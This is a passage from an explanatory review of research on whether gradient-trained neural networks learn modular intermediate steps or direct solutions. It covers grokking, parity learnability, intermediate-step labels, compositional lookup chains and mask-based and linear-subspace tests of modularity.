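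They then tested two new predictions. One was that a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. Accuracy on new pairs did fall from perfect to almost zero, and the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. This *ungrokking* is the strongest evidence for the efficiency account, because the network already had the rule, so difficulty finding it can't explain the return to memorising.

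Near the critical size, the two solutions should be about equally efficient, and a network might learn a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six finished with middling accuracy, including one at 83%. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which allows for a mixture but doesn't require one.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also assume that there are two distinct groups of solutions with nothing in between, which may be true of modular addition but is less likely for language.

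Grokking is only partial evidence about the choice between direct and modular solutions. In the grokking experiments, the network replaced a lookup table, which is the least efficient kind of direct solution. They don't show what would happen if the alternative were a compact direct formula, like the one for the toy equality task. Adding data would not make such a formula less efficient, because the same formula covers every example.

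### Basins and low-loss regions

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes grokking as a move within the low-loss set, from a memorising region with a high learning coefficient λ to a generalising region with a lower one. The paper derives λ exactly for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. In the typical case, each distinct neuron adds (w − 1)/2 to λ, where w is its number of weights, which matches the rough count for non-redundant ReLU neurons. For addition modulo 113, each distinct neuron adds 169, so a rule that needs fewer of them has a large advantage.

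The paper treats which region is preferable and when training reaches it as separate questions, and λ is relevant only to the first. In the experiments, estimates of λ during training tracked the start of generalisation, but this correlation doesn't show that the difference in λ caused the move between regions.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) compares the region of weights that fit the training data with the region that fit the held-out data. If the two regions overlap only partly, a network can enter the training region and take a long time to reach the overlap. If they coincide, accuracy on both sets rises together or not at all.

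This led Tian and colleagues to an experiment that complicates the idea of a critical dataset size. They trained on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 pairs. In the usual random split, (a, b) may be in the training set while (b, a) is held out. They instead kept these mirror images together, with both in the training set or both held out. The training set was as large as before, but grokking did not occur in any of ten runs. When they relaxed the rule so that only about 70% of mirror images stayed together, grokking gradually returned.

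Two training sets with the same number of examples can therefore contain different amounts of information. If we ignore the order of a and b, the symmetric training set covers about 2,400 different pairs, while a random one of the same size covers about 3,500. The symmetric split also makes the test harder, because no held-out pair has its mirror image in the training set. Some of the frequencies that make up the trigonometric rule started to stand out in these networks, though much less clearly than after grokking. Power and colleagues found that networks take longer to grok with less data, so the symmetric split may have delayed grokking rather than prevented it.

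### Program search or patchwork?

Some interpretability researchers see grokking as a small example of what deep learning does in general. According to the *program-synthesis hypothesis*, training is a search for short programs built from simple parts, each of which handles only a few inputs. The idealised version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, but gradient descent might do something similar.

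The hypothesis would explain why the same network can do well on new photographs when trained on correct labels, yet can also memorise random labels perfectly. There is a short program to find only when the labels are correct. Supporters of the hypothesis don't regard the messy internals of most networks as strong evidence against it, because someone who tested a games console's transistors one at a time would also find no sign of the program it was running.

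The hypothesis has two large gaps. Programs are discrete, while weights vary continuously, and nobody has precisely defined which program a given setting of the weights implements. Nor has anyone explained how gradient descent could carry out a search that is impractically slow by any known direct method. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't always predict modular solutions. In the storage example, the shortest program for a single chained relation is the direct table.

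Freeborn argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that networks usually end up with a patchwork of separate pieces that each work for some inputs. There are many patchwork solutions, and gradient descent reaches them early because fixing one region of the inputs at a time is easier than finding a rule that covers them all. Once the patchwork fits the data, further training does little to change it. A single rule replaces it only under sustained pressure for simplicity, and only if the task has a simple regularity that the network can represent. How the network receives its inputs may also matter.

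Modular addition met these conditions. Freeborn contrasts it with arithmetic in large language models, where other researchers found a "bag of heuristics", such as neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. Arithmetic is a small part of what such a model learns, so there is little pressure to handle it compactly, and the model often receives numbers in fragments. Freeborn concludes that making networks larger will not solve the problem, because it would only produce a larger patchwork of heuristics.

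Freeborn overstates how stable a patchwork is. The training loss keeps falling after the network gets every training example right, so gradient descent can still change the network. Grokking without weight decay shows that this is sometimes enough to move it away from a patchwork. The evidence does support the claim about order, since memorising came first in every case of grokking. A patchwork also isn't necessarily a direct solution, because its separate heuristics could include intermediate computations that each cover part of the inputs.

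The two views differ most when a network has spare capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters could store 2 million bits. The ten tables of single facts and all 100 tables of chained answers total 1.1 million bits, so they would fill just over half of that capacity. The program-synthesis hypothesis predicts that training will still find the chained solution, because it is shorter. Freeborn's account implies that the network will probably keep the separate answers unless weight decay or something like it penalizes them.

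## Can gradient descent find the intermediate step?

Even if the simplest solution is modular, training may never find it. Gradient descent reduces a loss that depends only on the final answer, so it strengthens a partly learned first step only if that step already improves the answer.

Whether gradient descent finds the intermediate step can depend on the data. In the toy equality task, the items are random whole numbers from 1 to 4, so a and b match a quarter of the time. A network that computes only whether a = b can do better than guessing, because the answer is TRUE with probability ¼ if they match and ¾ if they don't. This lowers the best possible average loss from 0.66 to 0.56. If we instead choose the examples so that each pair matches half the time, independently of the other pair, the chance of TRUE is ½ whether or not a = b. The loss then stays at 0.69 until the network also compares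 c with d and combines the two results.

### Regularities that need recoding

Parity, the task of checking whether an even number of bits are 1, has this property at every stage. With three random bits, if the first two are 1 and 0, the answer depends entirely on the third, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. More generally, with k random bits, knowing any k − 1 of them leaves the answer at 50–50, the same as knowing none, whatever their values.

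Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, placed parity in a wider class of problems. They separated regularities that are directly visible in the training data (type-1) from those that appear only after recoding (type-2). They gave this small example, in which a learner has to predict the output from the two numbers.

| First number | Second number | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
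| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first number on its own doesn't help predict the output, which is 1 half the time for every value of that number. The second number helps a little, because the output is 1 in two of the three cases where that number is 2. The difference between the numbers always determines the output, but a learner has to discover that recoding. The original data has a finite number of frequencies to check, while the number of possible recodings is unlimited. Parity is purely type-2, because the output is 1 exactly half the time given any part of the input short of the whole.

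Clark and Thornton trained a range of networks on 12 of the 16 cases of four-bit parity. The error on those 12 usually fell to almost zero within 1,000 passes through the data, but performance on the other four never rose much above chance. Gradient descent had found a solution that fit the training cases but wasn't parity. An incomplete training set also contains misleading clues. Of the eight inputs that start with 1, four are TRUE. If we hold out 1111, which is TRUE, three of the remaining seven are TRUE and four are FALSE, so the frequencies in the training set favour the wrong answer for the missing case. Bullinaria's random searches led to the same kind of mistake.

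Their remedy was to learn in stages, so that the results of easy tasks become inputs to harder ones. One example is judging which of two poker hands wins, given only the numbers and suits of the cards. Almost nothing about a single card predicts the winner. But once a learner has one detector for straights and another for two pairs, it can easily learn that a straight beats two pairs.

### How weak the signal gets

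A network can memorise a small training set, which hides the missing gradient. The problem is clearer when every example is new. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measured how much the gradient reveals about a parity of some unknown subset of d bits. There are 2^d possible subsets, and their argument for the squared loss comes down to three points:

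1. The target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the way the network's output responds to each weight.
2. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so the same response cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², where G measures how strongly the output responds to the weights.
3. Averaged over the possible targets, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a squared size of at most G²/2^d.

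With 30 bits, the typical size of that part is at most about G/33,000. Training estimates the gradient from random examples, and the noise in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so each step would need roughly a billion examples for that part to stand out. The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every network design, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help. In their experiments, a network with enough neurons to compute any of these parities did no better than guessing once d reached about 30.

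Parities of only a few bits are easier to learn. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), the parity depended on two to four bits out of up to 30, and many kinds of network learned it within 100,000 steps. If n is the total number of bits and k is the number that matter, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. That is far fewer than a search through all 2^n subsets would need.

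The loss barely moved for most of each run, but the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. Across a million runs, none succeeded early, and the time a network took depended mainly on its starting weights, which suggests that training was not a blind search. The signal for a weight from a relevant bit depends on how strongly the neuron's response correlates with the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits, while for a weight from an irrelevant bit it depends on the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits. Correlations with parities of fewer bits tend to be larger, so the relevant weights slowly outgrow the others.

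So a network may still be learning while its loss curve is flat. But these results do not show that gradient descent discovers intermediate steps. Many of the networks had a single hidden layer, which leaves no room for such steps. They learned which bits mattered and then computed the answer directly.

### Labels for the steps

If training on the final answer alone provides too little guidance, a trainer can supply the correct intermediate answers as well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with images of single lines that sloped either up or down. The network received k images at once and had to output the parity of their slopes. One part of the network processed each image and output a single number, and a second part combined the numbers, so the design already had a place for the intermediate step.

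Trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also supplied the slope of each line, it learned within 2,500 steps for every number of images they tried. Without the slopes, then, gradient descent failed to find a modular solution for three or more images, even though the network was designed to hold one. The failure in an earlier experiment of this kind had been attributed to local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead found that with three or more images the useful part of the initial gradient was tiny compared with the noise.

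*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that intermediate labels are enough for a recurrent network to learn the parity of a hidden half of its d input bits. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and applies the same weights at each step. During training, the researchers add a list of intermediate results after the input: the parities of pairs of bits from the hidden half, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer.

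Each new result depends on only two earlier items. There are about 601 million ways to choose the 16 relevant bits from 32, but only 496 ways to choose a pair. During training the network is given the correct earlier results, while in use it builds on its own. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at each step. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, that sum is 1.5%.

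Wies and colleagues prove that with these labels, the number of training steps needed grows only polynomially with d. Without them, the error stays close to 50% unless the number of steps is exponential in d. This second result applies to exact gradient descent. Training on random batches can avoid this limit in principle, though the known proofs use specially constructed starting weights.

The same gap appeared in a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base. It learned 32-bit parity easily with the labels and learned nothing in more than two million training steps without them. Wies and colleagues extend the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided the trainer labels every step of the calculation. They leave open whether a few labels would be enough. Their network writes its intermediate results as part of its output, so the theorem does not show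 that it would compute them internally.

### Chains of lookups

Parity is an unusual task, and a network can compute it without intermediate steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani et al., 2025) studies a task closer to chaining facts. The task starts with one of N items and applies k pairs of lookups. In each pair, the first lookup uses a fixed hidden table that the network has to learn, and the second uses a table supplied with the question. For example, a question might state that John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, then ask when John plays. The network has to supply the missing fact that a quarterback plays football. Every table is a *permutation*, which means it never sends two items to the same item.

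In principle, little data would be enough. With five items and 16 hidden tables, there are 120^16 possibilities, so specifying the right one takes about 111 bits. Each answer provides at most 2.3 bits, so 48 examples could be enough. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as N × k.

Wang and colleagues prove that a broad class of learners, called *statistical-query* learners, needs far more. Each query returns an average over the data, accurate to within some tolerance, and the learner uses only these averages. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because a gradient is an average over examples. Any such learner needs either N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least proportional to k. Since averages over n examples are accurate to about 1/√n, either the running time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with the length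 of the chain. For scale, 5^16 is about 150 billion, although the theorem does not fix the exact exponent. Much as with parity, learning is hard because partial solutions are almost uncorrelated with the final answer.

The task has a compact modular solution, which needs only log₂k + 1 transformer layers, or five for a chain of length k = 16. The first layer does one pair of lookups at every point in the chain, and each later layer joins neighbouring stretches, doubling their length.

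Training on easier examples too makes the task learnable. Wang and colleagues prove that if training starts with chains of length one, then moves to two, four and so on, the number of examples needed is only polynomial in N and k. The examples don't have to be in order. When all the lengths are mixed together, a layer gets almost no gradient until the layer before it has learned its part, so the network still learns the short chains first.

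Their proof fixes what each layer copies, so the network mainly has to learn where to copy it from. In a more realistic test, a standard transformer learned chains of length four from 100,000 examples that mixed lengths one, two and four, but failed when trained on length four alone. Extra tasks that reuse an intermediate result can therefore help both by raising the modular share of the low-loss set, as in the lookup-table model with several heads, and by rewarding the network for learning the first step before it has learned the rest.

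### Sharing can help or interfere

Weights that serve many tasks can also learn faster. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) showed this in a network with seven input groups and seven output groups, all connected through the same middle layer. The researchers trained 28 of the 49 possible routes from an input group to an output group. All 28 use the middle layer, but each group's own weights are used in only four, so the middle layer learns faster. The network learned to represent an item the same way whichever input group it arrived through, and it handled the 21 untrained routes perfectly. However, the researchers chose the active route for each example by hand, so the network didn't have to learn how to route information.

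Sharing can also mix calculations that would work better apart. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which an agent must reach an object. The input gives the object's features, such as size, shape and colour, and a position label unique to that object. The network must output a series of left and right turns, which depend only on the features, and another label unique to the object. With three features there are eight objects. A network that ignored the position labels could learn the turns from three suitable examples, whereas the full task requires all eight.

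The networks in their analysis are *linear*, with no ReLU or similar function between layers, so it is possible to write down exactly how the weights change during training. The network learns a few patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. In a fully connected network, the pattern that produces the turns always depends on the position labels as well as the features. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that, on any dataset of this kind, such a network never learns a fully systematic mapping, in which the turns depend on the features alone.

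"Never fully" can mean almost. From their equations, the share of the turn signal that comes from position labels is

kr² ÷ (2^n + kr²),

where n is the number of features, k is the number of copies of the position label in the input, and r is the label's strength. With three features and three copies at strength 1, which is the case they plot, the share is 27%. With ten features and one copy, it is 0.1%. The theorem rules out perfect separation, but a network with many features can come very close to it.

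Splitting the network into two pathways solves the problem, but only if the pathway for the turns receives no position information. Jarvis and colleagues also tested a non-linear network on images of three handwritten digits side by side. It had to name each digit and classify the whole number into one of 1,000 categories. In a single shared network, the whole-number task made the network slower to learn the separate digits and worse at naming them in new images. With separate pathways for the two tasks, the digit pathway made almost no errors on new images.

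The experiment shows interference between outputs, but it doesn't test the claim about inputs, because the images have no equivalent of the position label. A linear network also can't compute an intermediate result like "a = b", so the exact analysis shows how well gradient descent keeps two calculations separate, but not whether it can find an intermediate step.

### Starting weights can decide the outcome

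In the cases so far, gradient descent usually failed because it had too little to follow. It can also have two good solutions within reach, and the starting weights can then determine which one it learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, built a task to tell two such solutions apart. Each input contains a number x, followed by two symbols that stand for operations:

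| Symbol | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | add 5 |
| 2 | add 1 |
| 3 | subtract 2 |
| 4 | subtract 8 |

The network has to apply both operations, so the pair (1, 2) gives x + 6. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs with the correct answers. For the pair (3, 4), they deliberately trained it on the wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10. They left (4, 3) out of training and used it as the test.

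Transformers that started with small weights answered x − 10 for (4, 3), as expected of a network that has learned the separate operations. Those that started with larger weights answered x − 6, as expected of a network that treats (4, 3) the same as (3, 4). With still larger starting weights, the deeper networks did badly even on pairs they had seen in training. GPT-2, an early language model, showed a similar pattern.

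The two kinds of network also worked differently inside. In those that answered x − 6, the first layer merged the two symbols into a code for the pair, and the second layer combined this code with x. In those that answered x − 10, the first layer attached x to each symbol separately. The activations at the first symbol were then similar for different numbers and symbols that gave the same result after the first operation. This suggests that these networks compute that intermediate result, although similar activations are weaker evidence than a successful interchange intervention.

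Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small starting weights has to build up its capacity gradually, so it first learns whatever takes the least growth. Learning four operations takes less growth than learning ten unordered pairs. A network with large starting weights can already produce a wide range of functions and needs only minor adjustments to fit the data.

They call the first solution reasoning and the second memorising, but the second is also a sensible generalisation. The training data contain five pairs of symbols in both orders, and the answers agree every time because adding and subtracting constants gives the same result in either order. The rule that order doesn't matter has no exceptions in the training data, while the rule that the operations combine has one, the false answer for (3, 4). The experiment shows that starting weights affect which of two rules a network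 extends to a new case, but it doesn't show that large starting weights lead to plain memorisation.

The results may also make the split look cleaner than it is, because for each random seed and setting, Zhang and colleagues trained with nine learning rates and reported the best accuracy for each of the two answers separately. On two more realistic language tests, SCAN and COGS, networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better on new combinations than networks with large starting weights and weak decay. In COGS, the difference remained even when both kinds of network scored above 99% on ordinary test questions. But the researchers changed both settings together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the starting weights.

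### Long chains without the steps

One result seems to contradict the claim that long chains are hard to learn. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a large graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. The models learned each connection between neighbouring nodes as a separate fact. They also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end of a path. Working this out step by step takes up to ten lookups, each from a node to the one before it.

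The researchers gave no credit for intermediate steps and tested the models on paths whose end-to-end questions had not appeared in training. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on these paths reached 100% in some settings. Mamba, a different type of sequence model, also succeeded.

The models seem to have learned to match the two ends of each path without following the chain between them. A model represents each node as a list of numbers called its *embedding*. After training, the embeddings of the first and last nodes of the same path were more alike than those of nodes on different paths. A model could therefore answer by choosing, from the paths' first nodes, the one whose embedding was most similar to that of the node in the question, which takes one step however long the path is. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their starting values, so that this arrangement could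 not form, the models failed to learn the long chains.

In the terms used here, this is a direct solution, at least with respect to the chain, because the network doesn't compute the ninth node, then the eighth, and so on. It may instead compute which path the node belongs to, an intermediate quantity that a search for the expected steps would miss.

The arrangement of the embeddings is hard to explain. It appeared even when the models learned only the single connections, so the questions about long paths did not cause it. Ease of learning does not predict it either, because in small examples a plain lookup table formed in two training steps, while the arrangement took about 100. Nor does description length, since a table for this kind of graph needs at most twice as many bits as the arrangement.

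Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simpler two-layer model. The connections in a graph can be written as a matrix, which breaks down into patterns called eigenvectors, each with its own strength. Following connections for ten steps raises each strength to the tenth power, so a pattern that starts out twice as strong as another ends up 1,024 times as strong. The strongest patterns therefore carry most of the information about distant nodes. The two-layer model learned mainly these patterns, although neither its design nor its training objective explicitly required it to. It is still an open question why deeper models do something similar when they could use a table instead.

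The finding doesn't contradict the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, which applies to learners that see only full-length chains. The graph models also learned each individual connection, which amounts to including the easiest examples in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues add that most hardness theorems show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is. Exceptions include recent proofs that gradient descent struggles to learn the parity of all the input bits.

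The graph task also differs from the permutation task because its paths never change, so a fixed set of embeddings can record which path each node is on. In the permutation task, every question supplies new tables that lead to different items, so no fixed set of embeddings can store the result in advance. The graph models also had advantages that a language model might not have. They saw each connection in both directions, which was essential on the large graphs, and they had extra blank tokens that allowed more computation before answering.

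## What do trained networks turn out to contain?

Gradient descent sometimes produces a network that computes the intermediate step and sometimes one that solves the task without it. To see which happens in practice, researchers have looked inside image classifiers, networks that do arithmetic, networks that draw a single picture and networks trained on many tasks at once. Some found clean modules and others found hardly any. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things as modules.

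### Deleting the weights for one subtask

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) introduced a way to find modules by their function. The method trains a network, freezes its weights, and learns a *mask*, which marks each weight as kept or deleted. Gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the network still performs one chosen subtask, while a penalty favours deleting as many weights as possible. The surviving weights are the ones the subtask needs. Inverting the mask deletes only those weights, which shows whether anything else the network does depends on them.

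Csordás and colleagues tested networks for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and for reuse, where a function needed in two places uses the same weights both times. They found a fair amount of specialisation. In one network that could add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, the two operations shared weights mostly in the first and last layers.

The researchers found very little reuse. In the main experiment, a network received four two-digit numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The sums had separate inputs and outputs but were otherwise identical, so the network could have used one adder for both. The table shows accuracy after they deleted the weights for one of the sums.

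| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Each network learned two adders, one for each pair of numbers. A feedforward network can't process two pairs through the same weights at once, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time. A recurrent network can process the pairs in turn using the same weights, but it also learned two adders, even when the pairs arrived one after the other.

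The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits whose pixels the researchers had scrambled differently for each task. A new first layer could have undone each scrambling and left the later layers unchanged. Instead, the network used new weights in every layer for each task, and began to share weights between tasks only when it ran out of unused ones.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format. It must do this with weights that also transform the numbers, so learning a second adder may be easier.

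They also tested networks on SCAN, a task that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained the networks on every kind of command, then learned a mask using only examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked network did badly on combinations such as "jump twice". The researchers concluded that the network had used special weights for particular combinations instead of a general rule.

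The SCAN result is weaker than the one on addition. The penalty deletes every weight that the mask's examples don't need, and recognising "jump" on its own may take fewer weights than recognising it among other words. The mask could therefore cut the connection between "jump" and a general routine for "twice".

### Why a second group found modules

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) used similar masks and reached a conclusion more favourable to modularity. The networks saw four images of two shapes each and had to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A modular network would check "inside" and "touching" separately, while a direct one might compare each image with a template of the correct arrangement.

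The researchers learned a mask for "inside" and deleted the weights it selected. A modular network should then have become much worse at spotting images that broke the "inside" rule, but not at spotting those that broke the "touching" rule. They repeated this test for other pairs of rules, and for sentences with rules about singular and plural words.

ResNets, which are image classifiers, and a small version of the language model BERT mostly behaved as a modular network would, though not always for both of the rules in a task. In ResNets trained to check whether shapes touch and how many there are, the check for touching used a small, separable group of weights, while the check for number was more spread out.

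Lepori and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, and three of the main results did not differ significantly from the results there. This control is important because there are so many possible masks that a search can sometimes find a working detector in random weights. The method also requires researchers to name the steps in advance, so it can't reveal a decomposition that nobody thought of.

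A network can pass this test and still fail the test for reuse. For example, the hand-built modular network for the toy equality task uses one set of weights to check whether a = b and another to check whether c = d, so deleting either set leaves the other check intact. But both checks are the same function, so the network contains two copies of it. Lepori and colleagues would count this network as modular, while Csordás and colleagues would say it fails to reuse its modules.

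The two groups also divided the task differently. Csordás and colleagues mostly compared sets of examples, such as easy and hard problems, while Lepori and colleagues compared steps within a single calculation. Lepori and colleagues point out that nobody had searched the SCAN networks for weights that carry out "repeat" across all commands.

The duplicate adders don't contradict the counting argument about reuse either. In the lookup-table model, several outputs use a single result, which needs no routing because it is already in one place. In the addition task, one procedure would have to handle two sets of inputs. The lookup-table model gives no reason to expect a network to learn such a procedure only once.

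Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) found far more sharing between tasks in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*. Their network steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a chosen species, such as a crab or an octopus. Only about 1.5% of its weights distinguished one target from another, and about 85% of those connected the inputs that specify the target to the next layer. Every target uses the same sensors and controls, so this result fits the addition results, where sharing depended on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs.

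The 1.5% may overstate the sharing, though. The masks removed only about a third of the weights, so some weights may count as shared just because the search failed to delete them. The network also navigated about equally poorly for every target, so it may have needed few specialised weights.

### Two networks, one picture

Kumar and colleagues argue that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled networks. Their main evidence is the pair of networks that draw the same skull. The skull is nearly symmetric, so a natural intermediate computation is |x|, a pixel's distance from the vertical centre line. A network that starts by computing |x| needs to learn only half the skull, plus a few differences between the sides.

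In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the end. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, but random starting weights, to match the picture. The trained network matched it, but its hidden neurons showed no such symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output.

The researchers varied one weight at a time in each network and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In a similar network that draws an apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the gradient-trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers chose representative examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, and they published the full set.

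The evolved networks mix unusual non-linear functions, so the researchers also trained standard ReLU networks, which looked just as disorganised. To check whether organised features were hidden along other axes, they rotated the activations to align with the directions of greatest variation. This made the gradient-trained skull network look only slightly tidier. Changing weights along random directions still distorted its picture but left the evolved network's picture coherent.

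We can't easily generalise from networks that draw one picture. The training data include every pixel, so a network gains nothing from learning a rule that extends to new cases. With only one picture to draw, it also gains little from sharing an intermediate result. If it had to draw many different skulls, each one would act like an extra output head in the lookup-table model and make a shared |x| more likely. Kumar and colleagues propose this experiment for future work.

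The comparison also favours the evolved networks. At each step, a person looked at 15 pictures made by randomly changing the weights of earlier networks, and chose which to breed from. Networks were therefore more likely to have descendants if changing their weights produced recognisable variations. The weight test measures much the same property, which was not part of the training objective for gradient descent. The evolved skull shows that a well-organised solution exists, but not that gradient descent is unusually bad at finding one.

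The order of learning may matter too. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull, so later features built on it. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier study that used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce fixed target pictures without human guidance. Its networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target is part of the problem regardless of the search algorithm.

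Their evidence from large models is more limited. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials of each. GPT-4 gets both right. We can't tell from its answers alone whether it learned one procedure for counting or just saw more examples.

### Training for regularity

If a fixed objective produces disorganised networks, changing the objective might organise them better. *Are UFOs Real?* tests this with an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the main network's activations and reconstruct them. The main network is trained both to perform its task and to keep its activations easy to reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the added reconstruction loss should favour them.

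On the picture of a butterfly, the extra loss made the hidden patterns follow the butterfly's structure more closely while barely changing the output. The researchers also tested the loss on grokking, using a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, one typical run took about 79,000 steps to generalise. Adding the best version of the extra loss cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold.

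The speed-up suggests that regular activations are related to learning the general rule. But it doesn't show that the method produces modules, because a transformer also learns the rule without the method, only later. The comparison also counts only the main network's training steps, not the computation used for the autoencoder. And a regular pattern need not belong to a modular solution. The direct network for the toy equality task also has very regular activations, since every hidden unit is zero up to some line and then rises steadily.

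### Modules that single neurons don't show

Many studies look for modules among individual neurons or weights. This can miss a module that lies along other directions, as it would have in the small equality network of Geiger and colleagues. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how much difference this makes. They take the list of activations h in a layer, multiply it by a matrix Q, and split the result into three blocks:

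Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first block should carry what the network needs for function A, the second what it needs for function B, and the third everything else. Saha and colleagues define three kinds of modularity according to which matrices they allow:

- **Unit-level modularity:** Q can only reorder the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** Q can also rotate the activations, so each function can have its own set of directions, all at right angles to those of the other.
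- **Linear modularity:** Q can be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. The directions for A and B no longer have to be at right angles.

Each definition includes the one before it, so a network that is modular at the unit level is modular at all three.

To test a candidate split, the researchers use a standard from neurology called *double dissociation*. Deleting block A must harm function A and spare function B, and deleting block B must do the reverse. They score the split by subtracting the larger of the two unintended drops in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended drops, counting a negative result as zero.

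One of their recurrent networks receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue indicating which to report. Its accuracy is about 87% on each. These are the accuracies after each deletion, using the linear definition.

| Block deleted | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

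Deleting the motion block reduces motion judgements to guessing but barely affects colour judgements. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended drop gives a score of 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or about 0.28.

Saha and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks at once and tried to separate two that have nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at both ends.

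| Network | Unit-level | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Unrelated tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour, tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The softplus network is modular by all three definitions. (Its linear score should be at least as high as its orthogonal one, so the linear search must have missed the best matrix.) The tanh networks look completely non-modular at the level of neurons, but the functions separate when the researchers allow directions other than individual neurons.

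A flexible matrix might create a separation that wasn't there, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on the motion and colour networks. The learned matrices scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for matrices fitted to shuffled answers. The separation therefore reflects something about the networks.

The paper's results on vision and language models are weaker. The researchers found directions that separate an image's content from its artistic style, and a sentence's grammar from its meaning. They checked whether similar items lay close together along those directions, but did not test the effect of deleting them. Like probing, this shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses those directions. In the motion and colour networks, for example, the best single direction for reading out motion predicted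 it well, yet deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### How much of the evidence against modules does this undo?

Claims based on single neurons are weakened most. Earlier researchers studied the same set of tasks, found that most neurons in tanh networks respond to several of them, and concluded that these networks lack modular structure. That conclusion doesn't hold, at least for unrelated tasks. Some of the mixed results from masks might change too. For example, Lepori and colleagues found the check for number spread across a ResNet, but it could be a compact module along other directions.

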